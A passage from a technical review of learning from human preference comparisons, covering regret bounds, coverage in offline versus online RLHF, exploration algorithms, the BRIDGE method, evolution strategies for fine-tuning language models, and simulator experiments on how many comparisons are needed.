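Pacchiano and colleagues prove that regret grows at most as $SHd\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when the agent knows how its actions change the state. If the agent has to learn these dynamics, the bound still grows as $\sqrt T$, but with different constants.

The square root arises because the error in an estimate after $t$ answers is typically around $1/\sqrt t$, and adding this up over $T$ rounds gives about $2\sqrt T$. Regret keeps growing, but the average shortfall per round shrinks. If regret were exactly $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall would be 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, the same rate as the $1/\varepsilon^2$ of Xu and colleagues.

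These results hold only if the labeller is less reliable on close calls than on obvious ones. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly reliable labeller favours the worse policy. Suppose one policy earns 1 point in a tenth of its runs and nothing otherwise, while another earns 0.01 points every time. The risky policy earns ten times as much on average, but a person who always picks the better of two runs will prefer the safe one 90% of the time. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model answers less consistently when the gap between two runs is small, so the answers also carry information about the size of the gap.

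### Coverage and offline comparisons

All the comparisons in the robot's original dataset were offline, and no number of them would have revealed the danger above 4 m/s. Theorists describe this problem in terms of coverage. For language models, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the largest ratio between the probability that a policy gives a response and the probability that the reference policy gives it:

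$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon_r$ on the reference policy's responses, the trained policy's shortfall is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$. A trained policy that makes some response 50 times as likely as it was under the reference policy can therefore magnify the reward error by a factor of 50. If the trained policy uses a response that the reference policy never gives, $C$ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

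Song and colleagues compare two ways to train on the same fixed set of comparisons. One fits a reward and then runs reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs a finite $C$ for *every* possible policy, while reinforcement learning needs one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

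Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference policy only ever gives two of them, so only those two appear in the comparisons. A DPO policy can fit the comparisons almost perfectly and still put some probability on the third response, since no comparison penalises it. Reinforcement learning draws fresh samples from the current policy, so the KL penalty applies to the third response as soon as it is sampled. If the learned reward is bounded, the penalty keeps the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy within a known limit.

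Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44% to 50%, and the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also found that online preference training beat offline training when both used DPO as the optimiser.

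However, new samples scored by a fixed reward can't correct that reward. In the running example, a KL penalty might keep the robot below 5 m/s, but only a new comparison would show that it falls at that speed.

Coverage also doesn't require the data to contain the best behaviour, provided that the best behaviour shares features with behaviour in the data. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and a reference policy that gives each a third of the time. Suppose people compare only the first two and prefer the second. Training then raises the weight on the second feature, which favours the third response most. If that weight ends up 2 points above the other, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response is now less likely than it was under the reference policy, because the third response has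 become the most likely even though nobody judged it. This is the same extrapolation as from 3 m/s to 5 m/s, and it is right or wrong for the same reasons.

Offline comparisons are therefore enough when they determine the weight of every feature that matters to the policies being considered. The original clips determined the weight of speed but not of falling. A more cautious approach, which gives each policy the lowest value consistent with the data, can work with less coverage. In theory, the data then need to cover only the best policy, but Song and colleagues note that the known method is computationally intractable.

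### When one response always wins

The $\sqrt T$ bounds have a hidden constant that can be very large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of winning levels off as the reward gap $x$ grows, so a large change in reward barely changes the answers. The uncertainty in Pacchiano and colleagues' reward estimate scales with the inverse of the curve's slope. This inverse is $e^{x}+2+e^{-x}$, which equals 4 when two trajectories have the same reward, about 150 for a gap of 5 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10.

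Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to which responses are compared. Many methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the original reference policy. Suppose the current response is 6 points better than the reference and an improved one is 7 points better. Against the reference, the current response loses about 25 comparisons in 10,000 and the improved one about 9, so telling them apart this way would take thousands of comparisons. In a direct comparison, however, the improved response beats the current one 73% of the time.

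Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps raising the standard of the opponent:

1. The reference policy serves as the opponent at first.
2. The algorithm trains a policy on comparisons with the opponent's responses, and adds a bonus for policies that might beat the opponent more often than the data so far show.
3. The trained policy becomes the new opponent, and training starts again.

Even a weak opponent is useful, because beating it nearly always requires being better by at least some constant amount. If rewards span a range of $R_{\max}$, about $R_{\max}$ rounds of replacement bring the opponent close to the best policy. From then on the comparisons are close calls, which carry the most information. The total number of samples needed is on the order of

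$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. This replaces an exponential in $R_{\max}$ with a seventh power, but a seventh power is still steep. Doubling the reward range multiplies the bound by 128, and at a range of 10 the factor is ten million. The advice about opponents is more useful than the formula.

SE-POPO's gains were small in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a synthetic labeller. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for repeated DPO. A separate test that varied the source of one response fits the theory better. Between the second and third rounds, repeated DPO's win rate over the starting model rose from 87% to 91% when both responses came from the current policy, but only from 87% to 89%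 when one came from the starting model.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that some earlier methods can need exponentially many samples, so their exponential bounds are not just a result of loose analysis. These methods use optimism: they treat an uncertain response as though it were as good as the data allow, so that the policy tries it. In one example, one of three responses is worth 1 point and the other two are worth nothing. One of the earlier methods, VPO, can become optimistic about the two bad responses because it has no data on how they compare with the good one. It then samples the bad responses and compares them with each other, which doesn't provide the missing comparison. With a probability of at least 16%, VPO makes no useful progress for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the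 largest reward the method allows and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. This is about 11,000 rounds when $r_{\max}/\beta=10$ and over 240 million when it is 20.

Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and measure uncertainty relative to the current policy. Their regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, and only polynomially in everything else. This is $\sqrt T$ without a KL penalty and $T^{2/3}$ at $\beta=1$, so they accept faster growth in $T$ to avoid the exponential. They conjecture that this trade-off is unavoidable. Their proof covers only a finite list of responses with no prompts, and the bound grows with the square of the list's length, so it is of little use for estimating how many comparisons a language model would need.

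### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion. Their algorithm has no bonus for uncertainty. It fits a reward to the comparisons so far, computes the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty, and compares a response from this policy with one from the reference. Its regret grows only as

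$$e^{\eta}\,d\,\log T$$

where $\eta=1/\beta$ and $d$ measures the complexity of the reward functions under consideration.

The KL penalty makes an exploration bonus unnecessary. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy, so it keeps sampling every response the reference samples. The penalty also makes the objective curve smoothly around its peak, so a small error in the reward lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. Squared errors shrink like $1/t$ and add up to about $\log T$, whereas the unsquared errors in the earlier bounds add up to $\sqrt T$.

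This result differs from the warnings about weak opponents in three assumptions, the most important of which is the reward range. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time, so the reference policy always has at least a 27% chance of winning a comparison. In Li and Yan's example, learning against a fixed reference policy stalls for at most $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}$ rounds, which is about 11,000 for a range of 10 but less than two for a range of 1.

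The strength of the penalty also matters, because the factor $e^{\eta}$ rises from 2.7 at $\beta=1$ to about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Li and Yan cite values of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, which would make the factor more than $10^{21}$. Wu, Yang and colleagues ran their simulations with $\eta=1$, six possible responses and five features, a setting where their theory is most favourable. Greedy sampling performed about as well as optimism there, with slightly higher regret.

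Their regret also compares the learner with the best policy *under the penalty*, not with the policy that earns the most reward. At $\beta=1$, a response that the reference policy gives once in a million can become at most 2.7 times as common, however good it is. Greedy sampling needs few samples when the target policy stays close to the demonstrations. Finding behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows requires a weak penalty, which brings back the exponential factor.

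| | Opponent in each comparison | Main assumptions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Previous stage's trained policy | Preferences linear in known features; KL penalty shrinks as data grow | $R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$ samples |
| Li and Yan | Previous round's policy | Finite list of responses, no prompts | $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ regret |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues | Reference policy | Rewards between 0 and 1; fixed KL penalty | $e^{1/\beta}\log T$ regret |

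### BRIDGE and the value of starting from demonstrations

Most practical systems clone demonstrations first and then learn from comparisons. Macuglia and colleagues designed BRIDGE to show how many comparisons the demonstrations save. It has three stages:

1. Clone a policy from $n$ demonstrations with the log-loss, and estimate from the same data how actions change the state.
2. Keep only the policies that would produce trajectories similar to the clone's. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two policies produce identical distributions of trajectories and 1 when their trajectories never overlap.
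3. Ask for comparisons only between policies in this set, choosing the pair about which the algorithm is most uncertain. After each answer, update the reward and drop any policy that can no longer be the best.

The cut-off distance in stage 2 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and Macuglia and colleagues prove that the set still contains the demonstrator's policy with high probability. Policies that behave alike have similar features, so the more demonstrations there are, the less any one comparison can cost in regret. This gives the bound

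$$R_T\le\tilde O\left(\sqrt{T\log\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the demonstrator visits any state and action that it visits at all, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithms and constants such as the number of states.

For a fixed number of comparisons, regret goes to zero slowly as demonstrations accumulate. With $T=1{,}000$, the logarithmic factor multiplies $\sqrt T$ by 2.1 when there are 10 demonstrations, 0.8 when there are 1,000 and 0.1 when there are 100,000. The other term is also large if the demonstrator rarely visits some states. If $\gamma_{\min}$ is one in a thousand, it takes 1,000 demonstrations to bring this term down to $\sqrt T$.

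Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on four tasks: a five-state toy problem with 2 demonstrations, a 4×4 grid with 10, a simulated two-jointed arm (Reacher) with 20, and a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) with 30. They used the true reward to answer the comparisons. On all four tasks, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than both the cloned policy and preference learning from scratch.

They also measured how far the demonstrations narrowed the search on the grid, including when random actions replaced some of the demonstrator's. The table gives the share of candidate policies that remained:

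| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean data, using 100 times as many demonstrations shrank the set by a factor of about 12, close to the tenfold reduction that $1/\sqrt n$ scaling suggests. When 20% of the actions were random, even 1,000 demonstrations ruled out almost nothing.

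The experiments on the continuous tasks follow the theory less closely. Nobody can list every neural network policy, so Macuglia and colleagues built a pool of candidates by adding small or large amounts of Gaussian noise to the clone's parameters. They then filtered the pool by distance in feature space instead of Hellinger distance. On the grid, the baseline searched BRIDGE's filtered set of fewer than 50 policies plus enough random ones to make 1,000. BRIDGE therefore started with a much better pool, as the theory describes, but the size of its advantage depends on how many bad policies the baseline had to search. Both methods learned much faster on Reacher when the features resembled the true reward.

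The proof assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Regret vanishes with unlimited demonstrations because cloning alone would then recover the best policy. BRIDGE's guarantee therefore explains how demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed, but not how comparisons can lead past the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is not optimal, the set can exclude better policies. Random mistakes leave the set wide, as the table shows, but a demonstrator who consistently runs at 3 m/s produces clean data, and the set narrows around that speed. With enough demonstrations, it would exclude the run at 4 m/s before any comparison was made. Macuglia and colleagues found a similar effect in their Reacher experiments when they made the cut-off distance too small. The filter removed the best candidates, and later comparisons could not bring them back.

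## Theory of searching over parameters instead of actions

For its continuous tasks, BRIDGE made candidate policies by adding Gaussian noise to the parameters of a behaviourally cloned policy. Evolution strategies add noise to a policy's parameters in every round. Each noisy copy keeps the same parameters for a whole episode, whereas policy gradient methods vary individual actions. Evolution strategies therefore work better on long tasks, while policy gradients tend to work better with large networks.

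### The gradient of a blurred objective

Let $F(\theta)$ be the total reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$. Suppose a walker's policy has a single parameter, and the walker earns 1 if $\theta>0$ but falls and earns 0 otherwise. At $\theta=-0.1$ the slope of $F$ is zero, so it doesn't show whether to increase or decrease $\theta$.

Evolution strategies replace $F$ with its average over Gaussian noise, which Salimans and colleagues describe as a blur:

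$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim N(0,I)}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, 16% of the noisy copies of the walker stay upright at $\theta=-0.1$ and 31% do at $\theta=-0.05$, so the smoothed objective increases towards the safe side.

To find its gradient, write the average as an integral over the noisy parameters $\phi=\theta+\sigma\epsilon$, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. Now $\theta$ appears only in the density. The gradient of the log-density is $(\phi-\theta)/\sigma^2=\epsilon/\sigma$, which gives

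$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

Averaging $F_i\epsilon_i/\sigma$ over $n$ noisy copies estimates this gradient, and the basic update takes a step along the estimate. This doesn't require differentiating $F$, so the reward can have cliffs and the actions can be discrete. However, the blurred objective can have a different maximum from the original. It gives a higher value to a walker well away from the cliff than to one at the edge, even though both earn 1.

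### Long episodes

REINFORCE multiplies the total reward $R$ by a sum with one term per action. Evolution strategies multiply it by $\epsilon/\sigma$. Salimans and colleagues assume that single actions are only weakly correlated with the total reward, and compare the variances of the two estimates:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{PG}}\approx\mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{ES}}\approx\mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}\big[\epsilon/\sigma\big]$$

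The policy gradient estimate is a sum of $H$ uncorrelated terms, so its variance grows nearly in proportion to the horizon $H$. An evolution strategy draws its noise once per episode, and its variance doesn't depend on $H$. If a task grows from 100 steps to 1,000 and the spread of total rewards stays the same, the policy gradient needs about ten times as many episodes for the same accuracy, while the evolution strategy needs no more than before.

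This comparison uses the plain policy gradient. Practical versions reduce its disadvantage by discounting future rewards and by using a value function. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to about 100, so a 1,000-step task behaves roughly like one of 100 steps. This biases the gradient, because a reward 500 steps after an action counts for only 0.7% of its value, and collecting more episodes doesn't correct the bias. A value function is a second network that predicts future reward. Its prediction replaces some of the noisy rewards that followed an action, but errors in the prediction also bias the gradient. Evolution strategies therefore have the largest advantage when actions have long-lasting effects and good value estimates are unavailable.

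### The cost of many parameters

The vector $\epsilon/\sigma$ has one component per parameter, so its total variance grows with the number of parameters, $d$. We can calculate the effect exactly for a linear objective, $F(\theta)=g\cdot\theta$. Salimans and colleagues score mirrored pairs, $\theta+\sigma\epsilon$ and $\theta-\sigma\epsilon$. Half the difference between the two scores, divided by $\sigma$, is $g\cdot\epsilon$, so each pair gives the estimate $(g\cdot\epsilon)\,\epsilon$.

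1. Split $\epsilon$ into a component $u$ along $g$ and $d-1$ components at right angles to it. All are independent standard normal variables, and $g\cdot\epsilon=\lVert g\rVert u$.
2. Along $g$, the estimate averages $\lVert g\rVert\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]=\lVert g\rVert$. The other components average zero, so the estimate is correct on average.
3. Its mean squared length is $\lVert g\rVert^2\big(\mathbb{E}[u^4]+(d-1)\mathbb{E}[u^2]\big)=(d+2)\lVert g\rVert^2$, because $\mathbb{E}[u^4]=3$.
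4. Subtracting $\lVert g\rVert^2$ leaves a variance of $(d+1)\lVert g\rVert^2$, and averaging $n$ independent pairs divides it by $n$.

The squared error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2=\frac{d+1}{n}\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves this as a special case of a more general formula. With 100 parameters and 10,100 pairs, the typical error is a tenth of the gradient's length. With 7 billion parameters and 15 pairs, the squared error is about 467 million times the gradient's squared length. The paper also shows that scoring each copy against the average of the others, without a mirror image, roughly halves the squared error for the same number of evaluations. The error still depends on $d$ in the same way.

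### Horizon against dimension

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, bound the number of samples each kind of search needs to bring the squared gradient down to $\delta$. With $p$ for the number of action dimensions, the bounds are on the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\delta^3}\ \text{for parameters},\qquad \frac{p^2H^4}{\delta^4}\ \text{for actions}$$

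The second bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters because the program can calculate exactly how each parameter affects the action. It needs trial and error only to learn how actions affect the reward. The bound does depend on the horizon $H$, because Vemula and colleagues' action-space method changes the action at one randomly chosen step, then multiplies the result by $H$ to represent the whole episode.

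For a policy with 5,000 parameters and six action dimensions, setting $\delta=0.1$ and ignoring constants gives:

| Steps in the task | Searching over parameters | Searching over actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.5\times10^{10}$ | $3.6\times10^{9}$ |
| 100 | $2.5\times10^{10}$ | $3.6\times10^{13}$ |
| 1,000 | $2.5\times10^{10}$ | $3.6\times10^{17}$ |

The two bounds cross at a task length of about 16 steps, but both are upper bounds and make poor forecasts. On Walker2d, Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy needed nearly eight times as many steps as a well-tuned policy-gradient method, although the bounds strongly favour parameter search on a task that long. The analysis also assumes a smooth objective and a total reward that stays within a fixed range regardless of task length.

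Vemula and colleagues' experiments support the direction of both effects. They trained a network with 21,840 parameters to classify handwritten digits, using only feedback on whether each guess was right. REINFORCE learned faster than a random search over parameters on this one-step task. They also trained small linear policies on two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and varied the horizon. Action search did better on short episodes and parameter search on longer ones, up to the 200 steps they tested.

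Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned large language models with evolution strategies, even though the $d^2$ in the first bound suggests that the method cannot work on models that large. They used only 30 noisy copies per round, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

### Only some directions matter

The linear example shows how a very inaccurate gradient estimate can be useful. A small step along $\hat g$ changes the score in proportion to $g\cdot\hat g$, which is the average of $(g\cdot\epsilon_i)^2$ over the pairs and is never negative. A single pair is therefore enough to improve the score, even with 7 billion parameters. Nearly all the error is perpendicular to $g$, so it has no effect on a linear score.

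More generally, suppose the score depends on only $k$ directions in parameter space, where $k$ is called the intrinsic dimension of the problem. Within those directions, the estimate behaves as if the model had $k$ parameters, and its squared error is $(k+1)/n$ times the squared gradient. With $k=100$ and $n=15$ pairs, this factor is about 7. The estimate is still noisy, but hundreds of rounds can average out much of the noise.

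Salimans and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear model in which every input feature appears twice. The model has twice as many parameters, but only the sum of each pair of weights affects its predictions. The search then behaves exactly as before if the learning rate and the variance of the noise are both halved. (Their paper says to halve the standard deviation, but the algebra requires halving the variance.)

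Fine-tuning a pretrained language model seems to be a problem of this kind. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters could work as well as adjusting them all. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites an extreme case in which updating 13 parameters was enough for a model to learn mathematical reasoning tasks.

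### When sideways movement has a cost

Real objectives are curved, so moving far enough sideways lowers the score. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate the cost for the version used on language models, which rescales the scores in each round to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $N$ noisy copies and little measurement noise, one update changes the score on average by about

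$$\alpha\lVert g\rVert-\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is the downward curvature summed over all directions. The first term is the gain from moving uphill and the second is the cost of moving sideways. The number of parameters matters only through the total curvature. Take $\lVert g\rVert=1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $N=30$, with a curvature of 1 in some directions and 0 in the rest. With 100 curved directions, the cost is under 2% of the gain. With 6,000 the two cancel out, and with billions the update would be ruinous.

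For a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 noisy copies, Dailey and colleagues calculate that each update moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill. During much of their training runs, all 30 copies scored worse than the model they came from, but the model kept improving. Their formula explains how. Random vectors in such a large space have almost the same length, so curvature lowers all the copies' scores by similar amounts and largely preserves their order. Averaging then cancels much of the sideways noise, so at their settings curvature lowers the updated model's score by only about 1/120 as much as it lowers a single copy's.

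*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that only a few directions in parameter space are strongly curved, and that their number doesn't grow in proportion to model size. Liang and colleagues sampled random perturbations of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured the improvement from the best of $N$. The gains levelled off at around 30 to 40 perturbations for every model size. The levelling off is weak evidence by itself since, as they acknowledge, the best of many random draws nearly always shows diminishing returns. The stronger evidence is that larger models didn't need more perturbations.

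They attribute the success of small populations to the many perturbations that improve the model. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dailey and colleagues saw progress even in rounds where none of the perturbed copies improved on the model. But the two accounts agree that $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ can stay small in a huge model if few directions are curved. Neither paper measured the full curvature of a language model, so the idea that few directions are curved remains an inference from how the training behaves.

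The size of the noise also matters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average update approaches the true gradient as models grow if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. A perturbation's length is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so this condition keeps the copies close to the original. If $\sigma$ shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge even on smooth cubic objectives. The theorem concerns the average over unlimited copies, so it doesn't explain why 30 are enough.

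Sarkar and colleagues also needed large populations to train a language model from scratch, and tested populations of up to 1,048,576. Small populations may therefore depend on pretraining having already found a favourable region of parameter space. Pretraining isn't strictly required, though, since Dailey and colleagues trained a randomly initialised image classifier with 60,000 parameters using 16 copies.

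### Using comparisons directly

An evolution strategy can learn from an ordering of the copies without numerical scores. Salimans and colleagues already replaced rewards with ranks to limit the influence of outliers. With mirrored pairs, a person can compare the behaviour of the two copies, and the update becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $s_i$ is $1$ if the person prefers the copy at $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$ and $-1$ if they prefer its mirror image. No reward model is involved.

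If the objective is linear and the person never makes mistakes, the average update points exactly along the gradient. Because the method discards the size of each score difference, it needs about 57% more pairs (a factor of $\pi/2$) to estimate the direction equally accurately. If a typical pair is so close that a Bradley–Terry labeller picks the better copy only 55% of the time, the method needs about 65 times as many pairs as with a perfect labeller. Larger parameter noise makes the copies easier to tell apart, but it also increases the effect of curvature. Comparisons of single runs can also favour the worse policy, as in Xu and colleagues' example.

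A population of 30 copies makes 15 mirrored pairs. Dailey and colleagues ran their language-model experiments for 500 rounds, so having a person compare each pair once per round would require 7,500 comparisons. This would take 10 hours at the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed for video clips, or 225 hours at the 1.8 minutes that Wu, Ouyang and colleagues needed for each comparison of summaries. These figures are optimistic for language models, because comparing two responses to one prompt tells a person little about which copy is better overall. Dailey and colleagues scored each copy on 800 problems. Comparing each pair on just 20 prompts per round would require 150,000 comparisons, or 4,500 hours at the rate for summaries.

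Direct comparison uses no learned reward, so the search can't exploit errors in one. But each answer contributes to only one update, because the next round applies new noise to a model whose parameters have changed. A second training run needs a full new set of answers.

A learned reward makes it possible to use the same human answers many times. In Wu, Ouyang and colleagues' method, the reward scored up to 40 sampled summaries for every human answer. An evolution strategy can also use a learned reward, as ESSA does. Extra rounds then take more computation but no more human time, as long as the reward remains accurate on the new behaviour.

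## Simulator experiments on how many comparisons are needed

Theoretical estimates of how many comparisons are needed to learn a reward range from seven to four million, depending on the assumptions, so a practical figure has to come from experiments. Most of these experiments use simulators, where researchers can measure the agent's performance exactly.

### Hiding a known reward

Benchmark tasks such as Walker2d come with a hand-written reward function. Researchers hide this function from the agent, train the agent on comparisons alone, and then use the function to score its behaviour. The comparisons come either from people or from a synthetic labeller, which adds up the hidden reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. Papers often report a normalised return, which is the agent's score as a percentage of what the same algorithm scores when trained directly on the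 reward function.

A task can reveal information about the hidden reward. In the usual walking tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent can learn something about falling before anyone has judged a clip. Christiano and colleagues replaced this rule with a penalty that the agent had to learn from comparisons. They also blacked out the score on Atari screens and dropped the penalty for large torques from the robots' rewards because a person watching a clip can't see torque.

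Simulator experiments show how efficiently a method recovers a known reward, but not whether that reward describes what people want. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated walker on the benchmark's own reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. They trained it to walk on both legs using 200 comparisons from a person.

Published comparison counts also understate the human effort in a new task, because they cover only the final run and leave out tuning. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) optimised every algorithm's settings separately for each task in *B-Pref*, a widely used benchmark for these methods. This is easy when a program answers the comparisons and a known reward scores the result. Someone teaching a robot a new behaviour has no such score, and each trial run with online comparisons needs new answers from a person.

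### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to walking on four legs. People made 700 comparisons per task. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made the comparisons for six of the tasks, and one of the researchers made them for the other two. Separate runs used 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic labeller. A quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy, and the rest came during training at a gradually falling rate.

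On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 synthetic comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the task. But on the four-legged Ant task, human comparisons worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because people were instructed to prioritise standing upright. These ratios are rough, since each human result comes from a single run and each synthetic result is an average of five.

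Atari was harder. The human runs used 5,500 comparisons per game, and results varied widely across the seven games:

- On Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the game score.
- On Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents with synthetic comparisons got close to that level but learned more slowly. With human answers, the Q\*bert agent never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.
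- On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved substantially but never caught up. They scored about 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.
- On Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game score or from synthetic answers. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat the one trained on the score by a comparable policy-gradient method.

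On most games, 5,500 human answers were as useful as 5,500 synthetic ones or slightly less useful, and often gave results similar to those from 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest the shortfall arose because contractors made labelling errors, disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated labels on narrow parts of a game.

The clips in 5,500 Atari comparisons made up at most 0.55% of the steps in a run. The human work took 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment. Christiano and colleagues argued that cutting the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, because labour already cost about as much as computing. Their argument holds for minimum-wage labellers and cheap simulated steps, but an expert's time and steps on a physical robot cost much more.

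The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a car learned to stay level with other cars for much of the episode from about 1,300 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and, with no reward to check against, judged the results by watching them.

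### Why a learned reward can train a better agent

Surprisingly, 1,400 answers derived from a reward trained a better robot than the reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave useful feedback earlier, because it tended to score a behaviour highly if high reward typically followed.

Suppose a robot has to crouch before it can jump forward, and the true reward measures only forward movement. Crouching earns nothing at first, so the agent needs many attempts to discover that it leads to reward later. The synthetic labeller compares 1.5-second clips, and the winning clips often contain a crouch followed by a jump. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the total reward over each clip, the fitted reward can assign some of the credit to the crouch, and the agent then receives that reward as soon as it crouches.

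The final score is measured by the hidden reward, so a perfect optimiser trained on that reward would score at least as well as one trained on an approximation. The learned reward helps only because real optimisers are imperfect. The human results on Ant and Enduro seem to show the same effect more strongly, since people favoured intermediate steps that counted for less, or nothing, in the programmed rewards.

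### When the comparisons stop too early

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, using synthetic answers. In one of these tests, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The learned reward captured only part of the true one, and maximising it produced strange behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

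This is the coverage problem from the theory. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so early clips probably show much more about losing a point than winning one.

On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clip, and above a certain length their judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest clips above that length.

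Another test trained the model to predict each clip's exact total reward instead of learning from comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari, where each reward was limited to between −1 and 1, neither approach was consistently better.

### Reusing old experience

The 2017 method used policy gradients, which learn from recent attempts and then discard them. Off-policy algorithms are more sample-efficient because they store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. When the reward is learned from comparisons, though, every new answer changes it, so the rewards stored in the buffer go out of date. PEBBLE recalculates all of them whenever the reward model changes.

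It also lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a comparison. During this phase, the agent earns

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^k\rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ in the buffer. The reward is high for states unlike those the agent has already visited, so the first clips show a variety of movements instead of random twitching. On a four-legged walking task, recalculating the rewards improved performance substantially, and exploration improved it further.

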